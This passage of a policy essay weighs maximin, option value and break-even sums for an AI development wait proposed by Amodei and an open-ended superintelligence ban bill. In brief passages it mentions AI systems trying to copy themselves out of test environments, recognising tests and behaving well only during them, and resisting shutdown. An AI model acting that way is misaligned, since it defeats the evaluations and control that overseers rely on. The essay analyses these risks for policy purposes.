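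By 2024 Sunstein had set out several objections to maximin while still defending it in some cases. He thought that pure uncertainty was rare, and that the rule was trivial when a precaution meant giving up almost nothing. In other cases, the losses matter a great deal. He wrote that eliminating the worst AI scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money.

Sunstein's defence of maximin depends on the size of the outcomes, which people can often compare without knowing their probabilities. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5 and another 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first. But if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and the difference between 10 and 15 matters a lot, the second is more sensible. If the drop from −5 to −6 means that somebody dies, the first looks better. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a far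 worse worst case, the possible gains are similar, and the safer option doesn't give up much.

A 60-day safety check might meet those conditions. A permanent ban on superintelligence meets them only for someone who expects little benefit from superintelligence, and most people who want to build it and many who want to delay it expect more than that. Sunstein nonetheless ends by calling strong protection against a catastrophe reasonable when its odds are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people then take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." That remark doesn't fit well with the rest of his argument, because excessive precautions also harm people.

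### The case for maximin in AI policy

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argued directly for the rule in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), published on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Two computer scientists had argued that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replied that governments already act on rough estimates of the dangers from climate change and pandemics. He argued that when a technology carries a substantial risk of catastrophe but the odds are unknown, governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and that for AI this means meaningful regulation.

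He also argued that the estimates have some basis. Researchers can separately estimate the probabilities that somebody will build superintelligence, that it will have harmful goals and that it would then wipe out humanity, and multiply the three. Each step has partial precedents, such as AI systems that already outperform people at narrow tasks, systems that pursued the wrong goal, and species that drove less capable ones to extinction.

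Multiplying invented figures of 80, 30 and 40 per cent gives 9.6 per cent. Halving each figure gives 1.2 per cent, one eighth as much. Each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so this method can show that the danger is worth taking seriously but can't settle a close comparison.

Tokson's two arguments also rest on opposing assumptions about whether the risk can be estimated. If experts can put it at around 10 per cent, a government doesn't need maximin, because an ordinary expected-value calculation could justify expensive precautions even at a much smaller probability of extinction. If nobody can estimate it, maximin supports regulation only if regulation has the better worst case, and Tokson doesn't examine what catastrophes regulation might cause. He does concede that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it gave up outweighed the harms it prevented.

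The gap matters less for the measure he had in mind. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but the governor vetoed it later that month. Requiring safety plans and tests in one state was unlikely to start a war or give anyone permanent power, so the bill's worst case was probably much less bad than the worst AI catastrophe. The gap matters more for a worldwide ban backed by military force, which could lead to war.

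### What a wait is worth

When a loss would be permanent, waiting to learn more can be worthwhile even if acting now looks good on average. The value of keeping a choice open is called *option value*, and MIRI's case for a long halt relies on it. The term comes from finance, where people pay for an option, the right to buy something later without having to. Sunstein's 2006 article applied the idea to regulation in an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should be willing to give something up to keep open the choice of preventing it later.

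Suppose launching an AI system is worth +100 with probability 0.9 and −1,000 with probability 0.1. The average is 90 − 100 = −10, so never launching, at 0, is better. Now suppose a wait costs 5 and reveals whether the system is safe. The developer can then launch only a safe one:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 = 85

If waiting reveals nothing, launching still has an average value of −10, so the best choice afterwards is not to launch. The 5 has been lost by waiting. Waits that reveal some but not all of the information fall in between.

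| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | −10 |
| Never launch | 0 |
| Wait and learn nothing, then don't launch | −5 |
| Wait and learn whether the system is safe | 85 |
| Wait for a test that detects eight in ten dangerous systems | 65 |
| Wait for a full answer, with a 30 per cent chance that a rival launches first | 55 |
| Learn that the system is dangerous or safe, but launch anyway | −15 |

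The imperfect test never rejects a safe system in this example, but there is a 2 per cent chance overall that the system is dangerous and passes, which gives an expected loss of 20. The figure in the row with the rival is based on the assumption that its system has the same odds as the original. The last row shows that knowledge is worth nothing if a developer or government won't act on it.

These results depend on the loss being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system after a loss of 20, launching now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, slightly more than waiting, so it would be better to launch and learn from experience. That is why a city can reasonably try AI tutors in a few schools, but the same approach makes much less sense for a system that might escape human control.

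Waiting can also be right when launching immediately has a positive expected value. If the catastrophe were worth −500 instead of −1,000, launching now would be worth 90 − 50 = +40. Waiting to learn more would still be worth 85, which is 45 more than launching now.

The White House's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis likewise suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision to gather data, and adds that delay has costs. Sunstein argues that the lack of information that makes waiting attractive also makes its value hard to calculate. Regulators can at least ask what evidence they expect to have by the end of the wait and which results would change their decision. If nobody plans to test anything during that time, waiting looks much like the row worth −5.

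### Deaths during the wait are permanent too

The loss of 5 from waiting may consist of people who die before a treatment arrives. Those deaths are irreversible too, so irreversibility alone can't settle the decision, which depends on how large each loss is and how much we would learn by waiting. In the example, even perfect knowledge is worth only 90, so if waiting caused a loss of 95, it would be better never to launch.

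By Carlsmith's threshold, a year of delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points. If a system that is ready to launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, a year's delay must therefore give the developer about a 7.5 per cent chance of finding the fatal flaw if there is one. If the system has only a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the required chance of finding the flaw rises to about 75 per cent. Both figures assume that the developer would heed the warning.

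Extinction differs from other deaths because nobody would be left to tighten the rules afterwards, as governments did after thalidomide. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argued that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty, which is also present in many smaller risks that societies can handle by trial and error.

Wiener calls the neglect of rare, extreme risks the "tragedy of the uncommons." People find it hard to imagine disasters they have never seen, and their sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. The threat of punishment is also weak, since no court could hold anyone responsible after human extinction. Wiener thinks the public worries less than experts do about these rare risks, although it often worries more than they do about familiar ones.

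Wiener accepts that societies can still improve their rules after regional disasters and near misses. When an AI system tries and fails to copy itself out of a test environment, researchers gain useful evidence, but only if a more capable system would fail in a similar way. If dangerous behaviour first appeared in a system able to hide it, years of trouble-free use would be misleading evidence of safety. A regulator should therefore ask whether small versions of the feared catastrophe exist. Where they do, gradual release can replace some of the waiting.

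Wiener's argument doesn't always favour restriction. Nobody could learn from extinction by an engineered disease either, and a permanent dictatorship might prevent people from correcting their mistakes. He therefore wants governments to weigh one catastrophe against another. Keeping options open also means being able to end a restriction, but under MIRI's draft treaty either the United States or China could block that.

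### How an agency could analyse such a risk

Phillips-Robins's proposal, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, would have American agencies start with quantitative estimates and then test them with qualitative reasoning. New text in the White House guidance would explain how to analyse catastrophic risks, non-binding principles would apply the same practices to decisions other than formal rules, and an executive order would require agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work. The reports would include expert estimates of each risk's probability and size, the uncertainties, and proposals for reducing the danger.

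The agency would estimate a proposed rule's costs and benefits as usual, but include fat tails and uncertainty about the main figures. It couldn't dismiss a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. If the result depended heavily on a low probability of an enormous cost or benefit, the agency would also have to give a plausible explanation in words of why the rule made sense.

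This second requirement is a useful check on both sides of the AI debate. A campaigner would have to explain how a particular model could cause a catastrophe and how the proposed restriction would prevent it. A company that claimed a delay would cause a billion deaths would have to explain which treatments the model would make possible and why nothing else could provide them. These explanations should add to the evidence without replacing it, because a good story can still be false and people find vivid ones especially convincing.

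Farber, whose paper the same institute published, would start from the view that some of the probabilities don't exist. The 2003 guidance already lets agencies present several scenarios when they can't estimate the odds, but he complains that it doesn't explain how to construct them or what to do with the results. His approach is better where experts disagree about how AI works, because averaging their numbers would hide the disagreement, but Phillips-Robins's is better where they differ only about the odds.

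An agency could use both and report a break-even probability. Suppose a restriction would cause 1,000 deaths and its only benefit would be a lower chance of extinction from AI. Counting only people now alive, it breaks even if it lowers that chance by one in eight million. If it also raises the risk of a war that would kill everyone by one in ten million, it must lower the AI risk by the sum of the two, or about one in 4.4 million. The agency could then ask supporters and opponents what evidence puts the true effect above or below that figure, and repeat the comparison under each scenario. If the restriction did more good than harm in every plausible scenario, the exact odds wouldn't matter. If it did so in only some, the agency would know which disagreement to investigate, or could look for a design that does less harm if the more hopeful scenario is true.

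## A full tally for a 90-day wait and for an open-ended ban

An agency that can't measure how much a restriction lowers the risk of extinction can still calculate how much it would have to lower that risk to justify its harms. The required reduction is at most about 0.2 percentage points for a 90-day wait, but could be 15 points for a 20-year ban. Two American proposals from autumn 2026 resemble these cases. Amodei's plan for pacing AI includes a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no end date.

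### Amodei's plan and its critics

The wait is one of five principles that Amodei wants in a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model (one of the most advanced) or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or training run that was too dangerous. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The government would also stop any model that crossed certain thresholds of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

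The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule restricts only this use, so a hospital could use the model as soon as the company released it. Patients would lose out only because later models would arrive later.

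Amodei argues that careful choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and that companies now need to slow down enough to make those choices. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Gould and Bostock answer that the wait would gain less than a year. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days. The delay exceeds 60 days because the wait applies again to each new AI model, but it stays short because researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and used its model too, so the two results are not independent. His estimate generously assumes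 that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could get longer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would delay a catastrophe by at most 84 days. The AI Futures Project's model gives a delay of about four or five weeks, less than half as long. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. He thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its rivals do.

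Lifland supports the wait but would make it longer. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also finds Anthropic's idea of good safety practice badly inadequate, but agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies that obey the federal law should still be open to lawsuits. People who want less regulation also resist Amodei's proposals, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic.

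### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Act would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". According to the summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, that phrase includes overthrowing or undermining the American government. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor advanced models throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves them.

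The Act's pause on other advanced AI development would end once the agency had rules in place, but developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

Sanders's main reason is that an AI smarter than humans could act outside their control. Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and objects to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Scholz's reason depends on the risk being very high, while Cerón Uribe's could persuade someone who thinks the risk is much lower but objects to taking it.

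Critics say the bill covers too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. If so, the ban would take away benefits people already have as well as possible future ones. The bill has little chance of passing the current Congress, where even milder AI rules have struggled.

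### The break-even sums

About 170,000 people die each day, so 15.3 million die in 90 days and about 1.24 billion in 20 years. Only some of those deaths count against a restriction. Let f be the share that the delayed AI would eventually prevent, after subtracting what existing models and ordinary medicine would achieve anyway. With 8.2 billion people alive, the restriction breaks even when:

cut in extinction risk = f × deaths during the delay ÷ 8.2 billion

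| Restriction | Deaths during the delay | Cut needed if f is 10% | Cut needed if f is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day wait | 15.3 million | 0.02 points | 0.19 points |
| 20-year ban | 1.24 billion | 1.5 points | 15 points |

The Act sets no period of 20 years. It stands here for a ban that a later Congress repeals.

Nobody has measured f. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, which suggests that f is high. Slow clinical trials postpone the loss from a delay but don't reduce it, so they aren't a reason to choose a low value.

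The wait in Amodei's plan may also delay later models by more than 90 days. If the delay is five months, Lifland's upper estimate, the needed cuts rise to 0.03 and 0.31 points.

Whether either restriction would achieve the needed cut depends on the starting risk and on how fast research lowers it. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Ninety days of research would lower the risk by 0.26 percentage points, and 20 years would lower it by 8.8.

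The wait passes even if AI would prevent every death. It still passes if the delay actually lasts five months, because the extra research time also lowers the risk. The ban passes only if f is below about 58 per cent. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, which is roughly what Scholz's remark implies, the ban would cut the risk by 44 points and pass easily at any f. With a starting risk of 1 per cent, the wait would pass only if f were below about 14 per cent, and the ban only if f were below about 6 per cent.

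### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table still uses the 10 per cent starting risk. Unless otherwise stated, the wait cuts the risk by 0.26 percentage points and the ban cuts it by 8.8.

| Assumption | Wait: cut needed | Does the wait pass? | Ban: cut needed | Does the ban pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f is 10% | 0.02 | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| f is 100% | 0.19 | Yes | 15 | No |
| 60% leakage, f is 10% | 0.05 | Yes | 3.8 | Yes |
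| 60% leakage, f is 100% | 0.47 | No | 38 | No |
| Nobody learns anything | 0.02 to 0.19 | No, the cut is zero | 1.5 to 15 | No, the cut is zero |
| Future people count fully | 0.02 | Yes | 2 | Yes |

If 60 per cent of the work moves elsewhere and is equally dangerous there, this leakage leaves only 40 per cent of the intended cut in risk. The cut needed to justify the restriction, measured before leakage, is therefore 2.5 times as large. This reverses the verdict on the 90-day wait if AI would prevent every death, but not if it would prevent a tenth of them.

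Dividing by 0.4 assumes that none of the benefits leak abroad. If a foreign company trained the models instead and sold the resulting medicines everywhere, patients would regain some of the lost benefits. At the extreme, if 60 per cent of the benefits reappeared along with 60 per cent of the danger, the benefits lost and the danger avoided would shrink by the same proportion, and the original break-even figures would still hold. A country that bans an activity but buys its products from abroad may be in this position.

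A leakage rate of 60 per cent is probably too high for the wait and too low for an American ban without a treaty. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up much of that lead, while a 20-year ban would far outlast it. At 90 per cent leakage, the ban would need an intended cut of 15 points even with f at 10 per cent, and would fail. The international agreements that the sponsors plan therefore matter far more to the ban than a treaty does to the wait.

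If researchers learn nothing, both restrictions only postpone the same risk. The tally is then a loss of 1.5 to 15.3 million lives for the wait and 124 million to 1.24 billion for the ban, not counting the extra time people get before a possible catastrophe. However, a ban that Congress never repealed could prevent the catastrophe even if no one learned how to make superintelligence safe. Patients would then lose the benefits permanently.

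Researchers are likely to learn faster during the wait than under the ban. Under Anthropic's 14-day version, safety and security staff can use the new model while the people building its successor cannot. Parekh also lists dozens of technical staff whom the company has already moved to safety and related work, with over 100 more to follow, though these moves don't show what the work has achieved. Under the ban, nobody could legally build the systems that safety researchers most want to understand. If research removed only 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year instead of 10, the 20-year ban would cut the risk by 3.3 points and pass only if f were below about 22 per cent.

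*Future people.* If future people get full weight, a delay must lower AI risk by more than the chance that humanity dies out from other causes during the delay. At the 0.1 per cent a year assumed earlier, that chance is about 0.02 percentage points for the wait and 2 for the ban. Counting future people therefore makes the ban defensible when f is 100 per cent. It makes little difference when f is 10 per cent, because the required cuts in AI risk were already about that size.

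People alive today face those other dangers too, so including the dangers in their tally adds the same 2 points to the cut the ban must achieve. If enforcement also added 5 points to the chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity, the expected deaths would equal those from another half a point of extinction risk. The ban would then need a cut of about 4 points with f at 10 per cent, which is still less than the 8.8 points it was assumed to deliver. If the ban also prevented harm from existing kinds of AI misuse, that would count in its favour.

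### Waits that depend on test results

A fixed wait delays safe models longer than necessary and still lets dangerous ones launch too early. Bostrom modelled an alternative in which developers test a system repeatedly and decide after each result whether to launch.

The model begins when a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists. Its chance of causing a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time this work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer tests the system. The chance of failing the test equals the system's risk, so a system with an 80 per cent risk fails four times in five.

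Even one such test is informative. Before it, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 50 per cent. A pass lowers that average to about 20 per cent and a failure raises it to about 80, leaving aside the safety work done in the meantime. But the tests are poor at distinguishing between similar levels of risk. If a developer thinks a system's risk is equally likely to be 10 or 20 per cent, five passes in a row would still leave a 36 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent.

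Bostrom calculated the best policy for a range of scenarios, and it usually involves a short wait because safety work and testing are most productive early on. Systems that start out very dangerous tend to fail tests repeatedly and launch later, while the others usually launch within a year or two. Testing sometimes allows an earlier launch than without tests, and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The gains were small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive.

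This suggests that when the wait in Amodei's plan ends should depend on evidence as well as time. An agency could let a model through after 60 days if it passed, and keep it back if it failed. The plan already allows for some of this, since the agency could extend the wait and the government could block models whose safety lagged behind their abilities. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects attempts to misuse them.

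Nobody has shown that tests can predict a catastrophe. In Bostrom's model, each test is an independent chance to catch the danger, but a system that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass every one for the same reason, so ten passes would be hardly better evidence than one. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and prefers limits on how much computing power companies use for AI research. He would still let the government block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own products. A company that has spent billions on a model will also have reasons to question a failed test.

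### Exemptions for narrow medical systems

An exemption lowers f. If narrow medical systems could save 60 per cent of the lives that advanced AI would save, a ban that exempted those systems would put only the other 40 per cent at risk. If f was 100 per cent before the exemption, the 20-year ban would need a cut of 6 points instead of 15. The assumed cut is 8.8 points, so the exemption alone would change the result from against the ban to in favour of it.

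Some narrow systems, such as the Swedish breast-screening tool, are clearly useful, but there is no evidence that they could provide 60 per cent of the benefits that superintelligence might. The sponsors' summary of the Act mentions no medical exemption. A breast-scanning program is clearly not a superintelligence, but developers might not know whether the temporary pause on "advanced AI" covered a large model for designing drugs.

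Better medicine during a ban would also reduce the harm of prolonging it. Bostrom tested an extreme case in which everyone's death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before superintelligence was launched. The best pause became longer, but not dramatically, because most of the safety gains came early and his model discounted future years at 3 per cent. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the best pauses were longer, especially for systems that were still very dangerous after several years of work.

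An exemption can fail if developers label a general model "medical" to escape the ban. Regulators could limit the exemption to systems that can do little besides medical work, but a model that designs proteins well may also help someone design a toxin. In the same paper, Bostrom suggests that AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise death rates suddenly than to lower them, partly because it could spread the ability to make biological weapons. So an exempt model would still need its own safety tests.

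### Staged access

Staged access gives a model first to people who can use it to reduce risk. Anthropic did this for cybersecurity by limiting its Mythos model to selected organisations. The company's 14-day wait applies the same idea internally by giving safety staff the new model before the staff who make models more capable.

The best evidence so far that early access helps defenders is Parekh's report that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding. But we can't tell from the total how many of the problems were serious, or how many an attacker would have found.

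Inside a company, the main weakness of the wait is that safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better AI researcher. If managers could call such work "safety", much of the banned research might continue during the wait. Embedded evaluators could check the staff's work, which is one reason to adopt them together with the wait. Outside the company, someone may leak or steal the model, and organisations without access remain exposed for longer.

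### Scheduled review

The ban in the earlier example fails partly because it lasts so long. Each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so each year's reduction is smaller than the last, while people continue to die at about the same rate. With a 10 per cent starting risk and f at 100 per cent, a three-year ban would cut the risk by 2.7 points, more than the 2.3 points it needs to pass. Under the same assumptions, a ban would pass only if it lasted no more than about six and a half years.

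Nobody knows these rates in advance, so Congress could set a ban to expire after three years and renew it only if the evidence supported doing so. Reviews can work when officials are free to act on what they learn. Italy lifted its block on ChatGPT within a month, while California's ban on new nuclear plants, which ends only when a condition is met, has lasted for decades.

The Act's pause resembles the Californian rule because it lasts until a new agency has written its rules, which could take years. Congress could set a deadline, but companies might then spend the pause stockpiling chips so they could move quickly when it ended, or lobby for weak rules as the date approached. Amodei's wait needs a review too, since the agency could extend it well beyond 90 days.

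A review also needs new evidence, so Congress would have to make sure that somebody paid for safety research during the ban.
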